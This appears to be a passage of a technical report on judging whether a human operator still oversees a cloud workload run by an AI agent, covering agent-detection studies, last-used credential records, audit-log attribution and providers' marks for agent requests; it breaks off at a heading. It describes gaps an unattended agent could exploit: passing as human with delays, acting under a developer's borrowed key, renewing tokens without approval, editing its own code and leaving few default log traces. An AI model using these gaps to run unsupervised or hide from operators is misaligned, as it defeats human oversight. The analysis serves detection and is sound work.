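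### AI agents that operate a browser

Until recently, activity in the console through a browser was fairly good evidence that a person was present. Ordinary scripts could control a browser, but they broke when a page changed, and programmers had easier ways to reach the same services. An AI agent can now read a page it has never seen, fill in its forms and press its buttons.

Providers now sell tools that let agents work on websites that require a login. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) announces a feature that does this without anyone logging in by hand each time. Several agent sessions can use one profile at once. A cloud console is a website, so an agent could presumably work in one under the developer's name for as long as the saved session lasted. If the agent also had the password, it could try to sign in again when the session ended. AWS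 also lets agents reach its services directly after the same browser sign-in that people use.

Google has tried to keep automated browsers off its sign-in page. Agerup (2020), in *Guidance to developers affected by our effort to block less secure browsers*, announced that from January 2021 Google would block sign-ins from browsers embedded in other applications, because criminals used them to intercept passwords. Google's *Sign in with a supported browser* now warns that it might also stop sign-ins from browsers controlled by software rather than a human. Google doesn't say how often it detects them. The policy applies at sign-in, so it may never affect an agent that takes over after a person has signed in.

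Several teams studied in 2026 whether a provider could detect the agent later from its behaviour on the page. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven browsing agents and 56 students used it to book flights, shop and post in a forum. Internet addresses and the browser's description of itself are poor clues, because many agents run an ordinary browser, sometimes on the user's own computer. Behaviour distinguished the agents from the students almost perfectly. Agents pasted or filled in text, or typed with average gaps of under 10 milliseconds between keys, and their mouse pointers jumped straight to each button.

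The result may not carry over to a cloud console. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the classifier used behaviour alone. Adding technical details of the browser raised it above 0.93, but those details largely reflected the computers in the experiment. However, the score also drops when the classifier mistakes one agent for another, which doesn't matter if the only question is whether a human was there.

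In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined visitors' behaviour on the page with how their software opened its connection and requested pages. On their test site, this identified six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Some agents could be identified before they interacted with the page, for example because they sent request headers that a normal browser wouldn't combine. Claude and Gemini looked almost identical at the network level and differed mainly in how they used the mouse and keyboard.

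Customers could not repeat either test with their own logs. AWS's sign-in entries describe the encrypted connection only by its version and the cipher the two sides agreed on. In AWS's samples, these are the same for Firefox, Chrome and a Java program that requests a sign-in token. The provider runs the console and could collect the missing data, so it is probably better placed to detect agents than any customer. AWS, Microsoft and Google do not document whether they do this inside their consoles.

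Commercial bot detection has so far done worse than research methods. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a website security company, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The seventh, Manus, was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. AWS offers a similar scheme, in which an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify which agent is visiting. An honest operator might turn this on, but it is optional, so a missing signature is not evidence of a human.

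Agents may also learn to behave more like people, and detectors may adapt in response. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified which of 14 language models was controlling a browser, with F1 scores of up to 0.96, mostly from the timing of its actions. Random delays made their classifier much less accurate until they retrained it on delayed sessions. They assumed that the visitor was an agent, so the study provides little evidence of how well a slower, clumsier agent would pass for a human.

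### What a second factor adds

How strongly multi-factor authentication suggests that a person signed in depends on the factor. A program can store a password, and it can generate an authenticator app's six-digit codes if it has been given the app's secret. A passkey is a cryptographic key kept on a phone, computer or security key, and the owner usually has to approve its use with a fingerprint, a face scan, a PIN or a touch. That approval is better evidence that someone was at the device, although some password managers keep passkeys in software, which weakens the inference.

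Google's log records the sign-in method, and AWS records an identifier for the device when its own users supply a second factor. A successful sign-in with a physical security key, under the name of the person who runs the workload, is about the strongest evidence of a human operator a sign-in log can contain.

Even so, it applies only to that moment. NHIMG, a site about identities for software, points out that a browser cookie confirms that a human once proved who they were, but not which machine or process will use the access next. The developer could touch the key, hand the browser to an agent and leave.

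### The example account after 90 days

If the example account is on AWS, its event history contains a single ConsoleLogin entry, for day 0, and drops it soon after day 90, but AWS separately stores the date a user's password was last used. Google says the activity report for its business accounts would keep the login for up to 180 days. Entra would still show day 0 as the date of the last interactive sign-in attempt.

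The same silence could have other causes, and the developer's absence could also leave a busier log.

| What has happened since day 0 | Console sign-ins since day 0 |
|---|---|
| The developer has gone and the agent works alone | None |
| The developer manages the machines daily with a saved access key | None |
| The developer has gone and a stranger guesses at the password | Failed attempts |
| The developer has gone and an agent signs in through a browser | Successful sign-ins, possibly every day |

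Ninety days without a console sign-in is much stronger evidence of a change if the developer used to sign in every week than if they signed in every few months. If a person signed in at random times, once every 90 days on average, the chance of seeing no sign-ins in a given 90 days would be about 37% (e⁻¹). For someone who averaged one sign-in a month it would be 5%, and for someone who averaged one a week, about three in a million. The last figure is far too low for real operators, because people don't sign in at random, and a long illness or a switch to the command line can end a weekly habit overnight. A customer with only the default event history could not compare the gap with earlier habits on day 91, because the earlier sign-ins would no longer be in the record.

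## Last-used records for passwords, keys and tokens

A *last-used record* is the stored time at which a password, key or token last authenticated a request. Providers keep it apart from the log, so it can outlast the log. On day 100 the AWS event history no longer contains the developer's sign-in, but AWS can still give day 0 as the date the password was last used. The record doesn't show who typed the password. It also doesn't show how often the developer used to sign in, because each new use overwrites the previous date.

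### The AWS credential report

Customers of AWS can download a credential report, a spreadsheet with a row for each user in the account, including the root user. AWS produces a new report at most every four hours and overwrites the old one. These are the fields that describe use:

| Field | What it stores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Password last used | Time of the last password sign-in to the console, AWS's discussion forums or its software marketplace | Repeat uses within 5 minutes |
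| Key last used: date | Time at which the key last signed a request | Repeat uses within 15 minutes |
| Key last used: Region | Region of the last recorded request | Services that don't belong to a Region, such as S3 file storage |
| Key last used: service | The service that received the request | What the request was for |

The 5- and 15-minute rules hardly matter to someone looking for months of inactivity. But because of them, a key that signs one request every 15 minutes looks the same in the report as a key that signs thousands.

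An access key's last-used fields can also show activity that the default audit log misses. AWS's *How do I identify when an IAM access key was last used?* explains that a key may show a recent use of S3 with no matching entry in the event history, which leaves out data-plane requests such as reading a file. An agent that only read and wrote S3 files would keep its key's last-used date current while adding nothing to the event history.

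Empty values are easy to misread. In the password field, "N/A" means that the user has no password. "No_information" means that the user has one but has never used it, or hasn't used it since AWS began tracking password use on 20 October 2014. In the key fields, "N/A" can mean that the user has no key, has never used it, or hasn't used it since AWS began tracking key use on 22 April 2015. The Region field also contains "N/A" if the last request went to S3, so even a key used this morning can have "N/A" in that field. AWS's command-line tools omit the date in most of these cases.

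AWS also has no record of password use between 3 and 23 May 2018 because of a fault, which did not affect the key records. If a user last signed in during that period, the report gives the date of their last sign-in before 3 May, which could be days or years earlier. Either date is now more than eight years old, so the fault no longer affects a judgement about whether someone is present today.

A more serious omission today is that the credential report leaves out long-term API keys for Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The report covers only passwords, each user's first two access keys, multi-factor devices and signing certificates. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a survey by a company that sells monitoring software, found long-term Bedrock keys at 17% of the organisations that used Bedrock. If an agent's only AWS credential were a Bedrock key, the report could show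 no recent use of any credential in the account even though the agent was working.

### Roles and services

Roles have no passwords or keys of their own, so they don't appear in the credential report. AWS stores the time and Region of each role's last use separately, but this record covers only the past 400 days, according to AWS's *RoleLastUsed*. An empty value could mean that nobody has ever used the role or that its last use was more than 400 days ago.

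AWS also keeps *last-accessed data*, which lists the services that a user or role has permission to use and the last time it tried to use each one. According to AWS, this data goes back at least 400 days, or less in Regions where tracking began more recently, and new activity can take four hours to appear. For many services it also includes the last attempt at particular control-plane actions, such as creating or deleting a resource, but it never includes data-plane actions. Failed attempts count too, so an agent that repeated a forbidden request every hour could look active.

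In larger companies, role records are often the only last-used records that can show human activity. Datadog found that 63% of organisations reached the AWS console only through a company login or AWS's own single sign-on service, up from 55% in 2024. Their employees have no AWS passwords whose last use could be checked. Everyone who can take on a role also shares its last-used date. If 30 engineers use one role, a date of yesterday means that at least one of them, or a program, used it. Three months without use is more informative, because it means that none of the 30 used the role.

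### Google's records

Google Cloud's Activity Analyzer shows the date when each service account, and each of its keys, was last used to call a Google API. According to Google Cloud's *View recent usage for service accounts and keys*, the date has no meaningful time, very recent use may be missing, and a key that has never been used has no date. A service account's usage figures exclude requests made with an API key that belongs to the account.

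Google Cloud's *Tools to understand service account usage* lists other gaps. Activity Analyzer doesn't track some calls to services outside Google Cloud, such as Google's office software, and one type of storage key leaves no record. Failed calls count as use, and in Google's separate usage metrics, a key can appear active because a system listed it while checking a request made with a different key.

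These dates all relate to software. For people, Google has the login log and records of OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. As at Microsoft, the application renews its access with a refresh token. According to *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019), Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use, so a program that renews its access weekly can keep the token valid long after the user has gone. An administrator can prevent this by setting a maximum session length for Google Cloud, which also limits how long these tokens last. If a user's token still works under such a limit, that is reasonable evidence that the user has signed in within that period. Google uses OAuth activity in its detector for projects without active owners.

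Google also tracks use of each *OAuth client*, the registration under which an application asks for tokens. Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* allows it to delete a client if, for six months, nobody has edited its settings and no application has exchanged a token through it. A nightly script that exchanges a token is enough to prevent deletion. In *OAuth clients claimed to be inactive but not*, a developer with such a script complained of receiving a warning in 2025 that the client had been inactive for at least five months. Another developer, billnye, reported the same problem with a client in daily use. According to the reply on Google's forum, some people with active clients received the warning because of an error in the recipient list.

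### Microsoft's records

Microsoft Entra calls an application's identity a *service principal*. One Microsoft report, still labelled a preview, lists the last activity date of every service principal. Another lists the last use and expiry dates of every application secret or certificate.

Microsoft's records come closest to separating people from software. The *servicePrincipalSignInActivity resource type* has separate dates for an application acting on its own behalf and for one acting for a signed-in user. An agent that used its own secret would update only the first. Each date has two versions, one for requests the application made and one for requests it received. Software can probably update the date for signed-in users by renewing a token, so a recent date there doesn't prove that anyone was present. A fifth field gives the latest date of any kind, so it doesn't show whether the application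 was acting for a user.

These records can also outlast the identities they describe. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use the Microsoft Graph to Report Service Principal Sign-In Activity* (2024) found 46 activity records that matched no current service principal, perhaps because developers had removed the applications or the preview had a bug.

The expiry date may be more useful than the last-used date. If an agent depends on a secret that expires in a year, it loses access unless someone replaces the secret by then, although a program could also do this. AWS access keys don't expire, and the keys in Google's sample output expire on 31 December 9999.

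### Personal and machine credentials in the example account

Suppose the developer uses a named AWS user for daily work, keeps a personal access key on a laptop, and saves the root user for emergencies. The nightly deployment job uses a role. The records on day 100 would look like this:

| Credential | Who normally uses it | Last use |
|---|---|---|
| Password of the developer's user | The developer | Day 0 |
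| Key on the laptop | The developer | Two days before day 0 |
| Root user's password | The developer, in emergencies | The day the account opened |
| Key on the agent's machines | The agent | Day 100 |
| Deployment role | The nightly job | Day 100 |

The agent's key signs a request every minute, so its last-used date is at most about 15 minutes old whenever AWS produces the report. The account's latest activity will therefore be dated today, just as it would be if the developer had been working all morning. The password and the laptop key, which only the developer uses, stopped being used within two days of each other while software kept using its own credentials, and this difference is the evidence that the developer is absent.

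The laptop key can also reveal a developer who has given up the console for the command line, who would leave no sign-ins but would keep the key's last-used date recent. A lack of recent activity in both records is therefore much stronger evidence that no operator remains than a lack in only one. It still doesn't rule out a developer who reviews code every day and leaves the deployment job to install it.

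Last-used records are evidence of a human operator only if somebody knows which credentials belong to people. The credential report gives some clues, because it shows whether each user has a password and a multi-factor device. A user with both is probably a person, and a user with a key and no password is probably a program. Lists kept by the organisation are better. The *Account Management* guidance from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) recommends keeping one list that names the person behind each account and another that gives the purpose and responsible department of each service account, and checking both every quarter. A provider wouldn't normally have its customers' lists, and a developer working alone probably wouldn't write one.

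Timing can fill some of the gap. A customer who saved a credential report every four hours would soon find that the agent's key had always been used within the past few minutes, even at 4 a.m. on Sundays, while the last-used time for the laptop key changed mostly during the developer's waking hours. The provider could presumably do the same with its own records.

### When the contrast breaks down

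A developer in a hurry might copy the laptop key onto the agent's machines instead of creating a new user. The developer and the agent would then share one key, and its last-used date would be today. Last-accessed data can sometimes still separate them, because it gives a date for each service. If the agent only uses file storage, the user's date for storage would be today, while the dates for virtual machines and permissions would stop around day 0. This wouldn't work if the agent also managed its own machines.

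When several people share a password, a recent last-used date doesn't show which of them signed in. A long period without use means that all of them have stopped using it, which is stronger evidence of absence than one person stopping. Security standards discourage sharing for a related reason. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, a guide to the security rules for payment cards, includes the aim that every action be traceable to an individual.

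Replacing keys regularly, known as *rotation*, leaves some credentials unused even when everyone is at work. AWS allows each user two keys so that a customer can create a new one, move programs over to it and then delete the old one. Between the move and the deletion, the old key is unused while the new one is in use, so comparing users is safer than comparing individual keys. If a program rotates the keys, the account will always have recently created ones, and their age doesn't indicate whether a person is there.

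A missed key rotation is weak evidence that the operator has gone, even if the developer used to rotate keys by hand, because old keys are so common. In September 2026 data from thousands of its customers, Datadog found that 30% of AWS users with an active key had one more than three years old. The figure was 29% for Google service accounts and about 13% for Entra applications, where Microsoft's expiry dates may partly explain the lower number. In Datadog (2025), 59% of AWS users had a key more than a year old, and the 2026 figures imply about 57%. Companies that pay for monitoring probably have someone looking after their accounts, so many of these old keys must belong to accounts with operators.

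Datadog describes long-lived keys as old and unused, but it gives no figure for how many are unused. An old key can still be in use. For example, the agent could sign a request every minute with a three-year-old key.

Emergency credentials should normally go unused. When AWS introduced last-used records for keys in *New in IAM*, it advised customers to avoid root keys, and it now uses security checks to tell them to delete any that exist. A root user that hasn't signed in for two years may be a sign of good management, so it should be left out of the contrast. Use of the root password after all other activity has stopped deserves attention, because either the operator has returned or someone else has gained access.

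### The 45- and 90-day rules

Security standards and providers have set many limits for how long a credential can go unused.

| Who set the limit | Time without use | Recommended or automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for application credentials | 30 days | Remove the credential |
| CIS, for accounts in general | 45 days | Delete or disable the account |
| AWS, for users' passwords and keys | 90 days | Remove or deactivate the credential |
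| Google Cloud, for service accounts | 90 days | Disable or delete the service account |
| Google Cloud, for dormant service accounts | More than 180 days | Send an alert if the account becomes active |

The 90-day rule is best known from the payment card industry. In *What is an "inactive user account" as used in PCI DSS Requirement 8?* (2022), the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the industry's security rules, defines an inactive account as one unused for over 90 days. It says attackers like such accounts because nobody is watching them, so a changed password could go unnoticed. AWS links its own 90-day check to this requirement.

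The 45-day rule comes from CIS, whose current text for AWS appears in Tenable's *2.11 Ensure credentials unused for 45 days or more are disabled*. Its stated purpose is to shorten the time in which someone could use a compromised or abandoned account. Gruntwork's *CIS launches new AWS version* describes the change from 90 days to 45. The period in CIS's general rule was instead lengthened from the one month recommended in an older version, *Disable Dormant Accounts*. None of these documents gives data on how long people who are still present leave their credentials unused, so the numbers look like conventions.

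They also weren't meant to show that anyone had left. *PCI Requirement 8.1.4*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, stresses that the rule applies to unused accounts whether or not the employee has left, and that long leave can trigger it. That policy is reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse, and AWS points out that a customer can always recreate a deleted credential. Shutting down a business's machines because its only engineer was on parental leave would do much more harm, and would need better evidence than a 90-day gap.

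In the example account, AWS's check would flag the developer's password and laptop key after 90 days without use, but it would pass the agent's key however long the developer stayed away. Somebody who followed the advice automatically would disable the credentials, other than the root user's, that the developer would need to come back and stop the agent, and would leave the agent's key working.

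## Configuration changes and who or what made them

A last-used date shows that a credential worked, but not what anyone did with it. The audit log gives more detail about *configuration changes*, which are control-plane requests that alter a resource, a permission or a setting. Examples include starting a virtual machine, opening a network port and giving a user access to a database. Looking up a setting doesn't count, and neither does data-plane work.

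In most modern cloud accounts, software probably sends the great majority of requests to change the configuration, so a change does not necessarily mean that somebody has just decided to make it. A person can set up a rule once and leave software to act on it for years. For example, software that adds a machine to a website every morning and removes it every evening makes 730 changes a year from one decision.

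Many companies also discourage engineers from making changes by hand. They use *infrastructure as code*, in which engineers describe the machines, networks and permissions they want in text files, and a tool such as Terraform compares the files with the account and sends the requests needed to make the account match. *Detecting Manual AWS Console Actions* (2019), by the security practitioner Arkadiy Tetelman, gives the usual reasons. Engineers who work in the console forget to undo temporary changes, leave test machines running and interfere with each other's work. When changes go through code, a colleague can review each one and the company has a searchable history. Tetelman's alerts for manual changes produced little noise, which suggests such changes were uncommon at his company, but he gives no counts.

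### Four changes and their sources

Suppose the log of an AWS account contains four changes to virtual machines on the same morning.

An engineer can change a configuration by opening the console and choosing a larger size for a machine. The log entry includes the engineer's user or role and usually the marker for a console session.

Deployment pipelines also make configuration changes. An engineer edits a file in the code repository, a colleague approves the edit, and the pipeline applies it. Commonly, the company that hosts the repository issues a token identifying the pipeline, and AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials for a role. AWS logs that exchange under the type "WebIdentityUser", with the name of the issuer, an application ID and a "user ID". For a pipeline, the user ID typically identifies the repository, not the engineer who made the edit or the colleague who approved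 it. AWS then logs the change itself under the role.

When automatic scaling starts a machine because traffic has passed a threshold, the log entry has an "invokedBy" field naming the scaling service. According to AWS, this field appears only if one of its own services made the request. The field doesn't rule out a person's involvement, because some services pass on a request that a person has just made.

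Some recorded changes come from the provider's own maintenance. *Non-API events captured by CloudTrail* describes events that AWS services create without a direct request to a public API. Another customer's use of a shared resource can also produce such an event, so not all of them come from maintenance.

| Source | Last human decision by the customer | What AWS records | Can it continue without an operator? |
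|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in the console | Moments earlier | The engineer's user or role | No |
| Deployment pipeline | When someone approved the code | The pipeline's role | Yes, if it runs on a schedule |
| Automatic scaling | When someone set the threshold, perhaps years ago | The AWS service | Yes |
| Provider maintenance | None | A service event | Yes |

Microsoft's *Get resource changes* describes an Azure record that gives the email address or application ID behind each change, the type of actor, and the client used, such as "Azure Portal". The actor is "System" for background changes unrelated to a user's action. The record also lists the old and new values of the changed settings, which helps distinguish a real change from a routine reinstallation.

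Customers can query each change in this table for 14 days, according to Carter (2024) in *Announcing the General Availability of Change Actor*. If the developer in the example had used Azure, the settings change on day 0 would have disappeared from the table by about day 14. Microsoft also identifies the client partly from the software's description of itself, a kind of evidence that Tetelman tried on AWS and later gave up.

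### Tetelman's rules for finding manual changes

Tetelman's company gave all its engineers full access to the AWS console and sent an alert whenever one of them changed something by hand. In 2019 no field in the log showed whether a request came from the console, so his rule relied on the name of the client software. It worked in two stages:

1. Select requests whose client was one of the programs behind AWS's console, or whose client name began with "Mozilla/", as browsers' names do.
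2. Discard requests whose names began with "Get", "Describe", "List" or "Head", since these normally only read settings. Also discard console sign-ins, requests from inside AWS and a few other harmless actions.

He and his colleagues tuned the rule for the services they used, and he asked AWS to mark requests that came from the console. AWS has since added a console-session mark, but some console actions lack it.

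Five years later, Tetelman, in *Detecting Manual AWS Actions* (2024), called his effort to list client names misguided. The list could never be complete, and somebody had to update it whenever AWS changed its console. It also identified only console changes, but he wanted to detect every change an employee made by hand, including those from the command line.

Tetelman's new rule checks the session name instead of the client software. At his new employer, staff could reach AWS only through the login service Okta, which set each AWS session's name to the employee's email address. The rule flags an entry if the session name ends in the employer's domain and the read-only field is false. Tetelman says this covers all manual actions, whichever tool the employee uses.

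The rule works because the employer gave nobody a separate AWS user with a password or key, and required all infrastructure changes to go through a *pull request*, a proposed edit to the code that others can review before it takes effect. Tetelman advises security teams to create such guarantees even if they have to change how a whole company works and face internal opposition.

A provider can't assume that its customers have done this. AWS records whatever session name it receives, and at another company that might be a user name, a ticket number or a random string. The developer in the example uses an ordinary AWS user with a saved key, so there may be no session name to check. AWS could apply the rule only to accounts where session names look like staff email addresses, but those accounts probably belong to well-organised companies with several engineers, so they are less likely than a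 lone developer's account to be left without an operator.

### Exceptions to the read-only flag

For the other half of his rule, Tetelman had hoped to replace his list of name prefixes with the read-only flag, but AWS marks many harmless requests as changes. He therefore published a list of 111 actions to treat as exceptions.

Some of them only read information, such as viewing the payments due on an account or listing database exports. Others, such as opening a support case, do alter something but are operational, so they could never go into the infrastructure code. He left out some real changes, such as starting a data-processing job, only because certain employees made them all the time. He warns that the list reflects the services his employer used and may not be exhaustive.

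Someone checking whether an operator is still present would want to include many of the actions that Tetelman's rule excludes. He designed the rule to catch changes that bypassed review, so it rightly raises no alert when an engineer opens the billing page every month and changes nothing. That monthly visit is more useful than a thousand scaling events for judging whether anyone is still there.

Google Cloud's Admin Activity log leaves out requests that only read settings, so someone searching for configuration changes can start there without a flag to filter those requests out. They still have to work out who or what made each change.

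### Agents that use a person's credentials

Both of Tetelman's rules treat a request made under an employee's name as the employee's own work. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but AI agents have made it much weaker.

AWS explains in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026) that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Kiro run on a developer's computer and use whatever credentials the developer has set up there. Without controls, developers often share their own administrator credentials with the assistants. AWS is mainly concerned that an agent can then do great damage at machine speed, but the agent's changes can also appear in the log as the developer's. If an employee at Tetelman's company asked an assistant to reorganise a database and went to lunch, the log could show an hour of changes under the employee's email address, and Tetelman's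 rule would flag them all as manual.

That hour is still evidence that the employee was there in the morning. How far the evidence can mislead depends on how long the credentials last. AWS's browser-based command-line login, for example, expires after 12 hours, so an agent that relied on it would normally have to stop until somebody logged in again. A saved access key has no such limit, so an agent with the key from the developer's laptop could keep making changes under the developer's name for years.

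A person's name in a record can also be misleading when no AI is involved. AWS lets customers give an outside supplier temporary access to their account. In one of AWS's sample entries, the role the supplier uses is called "Alice", but a separate field shows that the request came from the supplier's account. Anyone who read only the role's name could think Alice had done the supplier's work.

Agents that run on servers are easier to recognize if they have their own identities. On AWS, such an agent typically uses a role the customer chose, and AWS advises customers to label these roles as belonging to agents. Microsoft has a separate type of identity for agents, Entra Agent ID. Compass Security (2026), a security testing firm, found no restriction on the Azure roles that such an identity could hold, including Owner, which gives full control over resources.

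AWS says its managed server for AI tools gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS programming interfaces. An agent with enough permission could therefore alter its own infrastructure, for example by enlarging a disk that was filling up, starting another machine or changing its network settings.

Agents also make the content of a change weaker evidence that a human is present. A script usually repeats the same few requests, so an unusual request at an irregular time used to suggest that a person was dealing with a problem. But an agent can notice a full disk at 3 a.m., look up the cause and fix it. Unless the log entry identifies the agent, the change may look just like an on-call engineer's work.

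### AWS's marks for requests from AI tools

AWS now marks some requests that agents make. The marks depend on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools. An *MCP server* is a program that offers such tools to an agent and carries out the agent's requests. In late 2025 AWS launched previews of four MCP servers that it runs itself, including one that can call most AWS services.

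When an agent sends a request through one of these servers, the server adds two *context keys*, which are facts about a request that AWS's permission rules can test. In *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2026), AWS defines them as follows:

| Context key | Value |
|---|---|
| `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` | True if the request came through any MCP server that AWS runs |
| `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` | The name of the particular server |

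AWS introduced the keys so that customers could set different limits for agents and people who share a role. A rule could let a developer delete files but refuse the same request if it came through an MCP server. AWS adds the keys itself, and callers can't forge them.

The keys don't appear in CloudTrail's default event history, but the log entry shows the MCP server in the fields for the calling service, source address and client software. The entry still lists the developer's role as the principal, so a customer could improve on Tetelman's rule by separating out these requests.

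AWS says it classifies requests made through its MCP servers as data events, which it logs only if the customer turns that logging on. Its sample log entry is for reading a file, which would be a data event anyway, so the sample does not show whether AWS also classifies changes to settings this way. If it does, a developer who managed an account through an AI assistant could leave few traces in the default event history. AWS could presumably still count the requests, since its servers mark them.

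The larger gap is that agents don't have to use an MCP server. Coding assistants can usually run commands on the developer's computer, and AWS states that a request sent this way goes straight to the service without the context keys. A rule that stops an agent from deleting files through the MCP server wouldn't stop it from deleting them with the command-line tool. The absence of the context keys is therefore no evidence that a human made the request.

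A mark also doesn't show that the agent was working alone, because the keys record the route a request took, not whether anyone was supervising. A developer may have typed the instruction seconds earlier and be waiting for the result. AWS describes the keys as separating "AI-driven" from "human-initiated" actions, but a request is both when a person asks an agent to make it.

Two other marks cover some of the remaining cases. Customers who run their own MCP servers can change the code to label each session as AI-driven, although AWS points out that they then have to trust that nobody has altered the server. The client-software field also identifies Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, when it runs commands, according to AWS News (2025). This second mark covers direct requests, but only from that assistant.

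### What Microsoft and Google record

Google marks MCP requests in its logs much as AWS does. According to Google Cloud, requests through its own MCP servers appear under a service name that ends in "/mcp". In an example from Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, the customer grants access to an ordinary user, who also needs permission for the underlying service. A change could therefore appear under a person's name, with only the service name to show that an AI tool was involved. Settings changes made through these servers go into the Admin Activity log, which is always on, so they may be easier to find than on AWS.

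Microsoft gives each agent its own identity. The company's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* says that these identities appear in the sign-in logs with new "agentType" values, which customers' existing monitoring rules don't recognise. When a registered agent acts for a user, the log can identify both the agent and the user. The security firm Red Canary shows this with a record of an email that an agent sent on a person's behalf. But an assistant that borrowed a developer's login would probably have no agent identity for the log to record.

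The opposite error also occurs. Coronado (2026) built an agent that passed each user's identity to a tool. A Microsoft support moderator explained that once the agent was published to Microsoft 365 Copilot, it would call the tool under a single application identity. The tool's records would then show only one piece of software, even if many people were giving the agent instructions.

The most useful records of supervision come from products that log it directly. Microsoft sells an agent that investigates and fixes incidents in cloud systems. According to Microsoft, the agent's log records whether it handled each incident in "autonomous" or "review" mode, and each time someone approves or rejects a proposed action. An approval is good evidence that someone was watching at the time. However, the log is kept in the customer's monitoring store and covers only this product. The audit log for Datadog's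 monitoring software has a comparable field that labels some agent actions as autonomous with no delegating user, but Datadog doesn't yet track all of its agents this way.

### Authorising an agent since mid-2026

In mid-2026 AWS began letting agents connect to its main MCP server through OAuth, a change the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026) described in July. An agent can now get access in two main ways, only one of which requires a person to take part.

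In the interactive version, the agent sends the developer to AWS's sign-in page. The developer signs in, reads what the agent is asking for and approves it. The agent then gets a refresh token and an access token that lasts up to an hour. In the non-interactive version, the agent exchanges AWS credentials it already has for an access token, and nobody has to approve anything. AWS lists AI agents running automated workflows among the intended uses. An unattended agent with a long-lived key could presumably keep getting new tokens this way as long as the key worked.

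AWS says in *Configure OAuth access to AWS MCP Server* that CloudTrail records the approval, each new token, which version the agent used and an identifier for the sign-in session. According to AWS, the agent's later requests carry the same identifier. A customer could therefore trace a change an agent made today back to when a person last approved that agent in a browser.

This is better evidence than a mark showing only that an AI tool was involved, because it dates the last known human decision. But someone who approved an agent in May may have stopped watching it in June, and an agent that can operate a browser might be able to click the approval button. The log entries also need careful reading, because in AWS's samples a browser approval and a token renewal by a command-line program appear about a minute apart under the same role. AWS marks both as read-only, so applying Tetelman's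 rule would exclude the record of a person's decision to let an agent into the account.

### Approval in a code repository

In a company that follows Tetelman's advice, the most important human decisions happen outside the cloud account. An engineer proposes a change to the code, a colleague approves it, and a pipeline applies it. The repository records who proposed the change, who approved it, when, and exactly what they saw.

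A recent approval is probably better evidence of a human operator than most entries in the account. A console sign-in shows that someone had access, but an approval concerns the workload and usually comes from a person who is supposed to understand it. Approvals can also identify operators who never open the console and have no cloud credentials. Gilat and colleagues' ownership system used this kind of evidence to trace machines through a pipeline to the people named in a code change.

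The repository's record of a change is better evidence than the cloud account's only if a person has to review the code. Some teams let software approve routine updates, and people sometimes approve changes without reading them. An agent that can write code may also be working through a developer's repository account, so the repository can have the same problem of borrowed credentials as the cloud account. Even a careful reviewer may not have permission to stop the machines, and so may not be an operator.

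A long gap without approvals is weak evidence that the operator is absent. Finished software can run for a year without needing a change, and its operator may be watching a dashboard the whole time.

The cloud provider often can't see the approvals because another company hosts the repository. Microsoft owns GitHub, the best-known host, so it holds both sets of records for some customers, but privacy law and contracts may restrict how it combines them.

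A provider can still learn from the changes a pipeline makes, though their content is more informative than their number. AWS's log includes the details sent with most requests, and Azure's change records give old and new values. If a pipeline installs version 41 of a program every night for three months, nobody needs to have approved anything since version 41. But if it installs version 42 on Tuesday and version 43 on Friday, somebody or something has been changing the code.

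### Changes in the example account after day 0

Suppose the nightly deployment job also restarts each of the two machines and labels each with the newly installed version. If the job sends every restart and label as a separate request, it makes four changes a night. By day 90, the AWS event history would contain about 360 changes by the job and one by the developer.

The number of changes alone would make the account look busy and well maintained. Separating the changes by principal helps because it shows that the deployment role made all the recent ones, but that would also be true if the developer were still reviewing code. The version labels can distinguish some of the possibilities.

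| What has happened since day 0 | Changes in the account |
|---|---|
| The developer has gone and the code stays the same | Four a night, always with the same version |
| The developer approves new code every week | Four a night, with a new version each week |
| The developer has gone and the agent edits its own code | Four a night, with a new version whenever the agent makes one |
| The developer has gone and the agent manages its own machines | Four a night, plus irregular changes under the agent's user entry |

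If the same version runs for ninety nights, the developer may be absent or may just be satisfied with the software. New versions would once have been fairly good evidence that the developer was still at work, but now an agent with access to the repository could produce them too, and the account's log might look the same either way. The repository would show whose credentials approved each version, but it would name the developer if the agent had been using the developer's credentials.

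## Support cases, billing updates and replies to notices

Sign-ins, last-used dates and configuration changes record activity by people or programs using the account. A provider also deals with the customer directly when it answers support cases, charges a card or sends a warning. These dealings are separate evidence because they come from outside the workload, and a reply usually requires someone to understand a question. A deployment job that has changed settings every night for years can't explain why a machine has been sending spam.

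Providers don't seem to publish how often customers get in touch, so the frequencies in this table are rough estimates.

| Trace | Who holds the record | How often a present customer leaves it | What its absence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening or answering a support case | The provider's support team and the customer | Never, for many small customers | Almost nothing |
| Replacing an expired card | The provider's billing system | Every few years | Nothing while payments succeed, more once they fail |
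| Changing contact details | The provider | Every few years or never | Almost nothing |
| Accepting new terms | Usually nobody | Once, on opening the account | Nothing |
| Acting on a retirement notice | The provider, in the audit log | Only when the provider withdraws something the customer uses | Something, if the workload then breaks |
| Answering a security or abuse notice | The provider's security or abuse team | Rarely | A good deal, if the notice threatens loss of service |
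| Mail that bounces | The provider's mail system | Rarely | Little, since a mailbox can accept mail that nobody reads |

### Support cases

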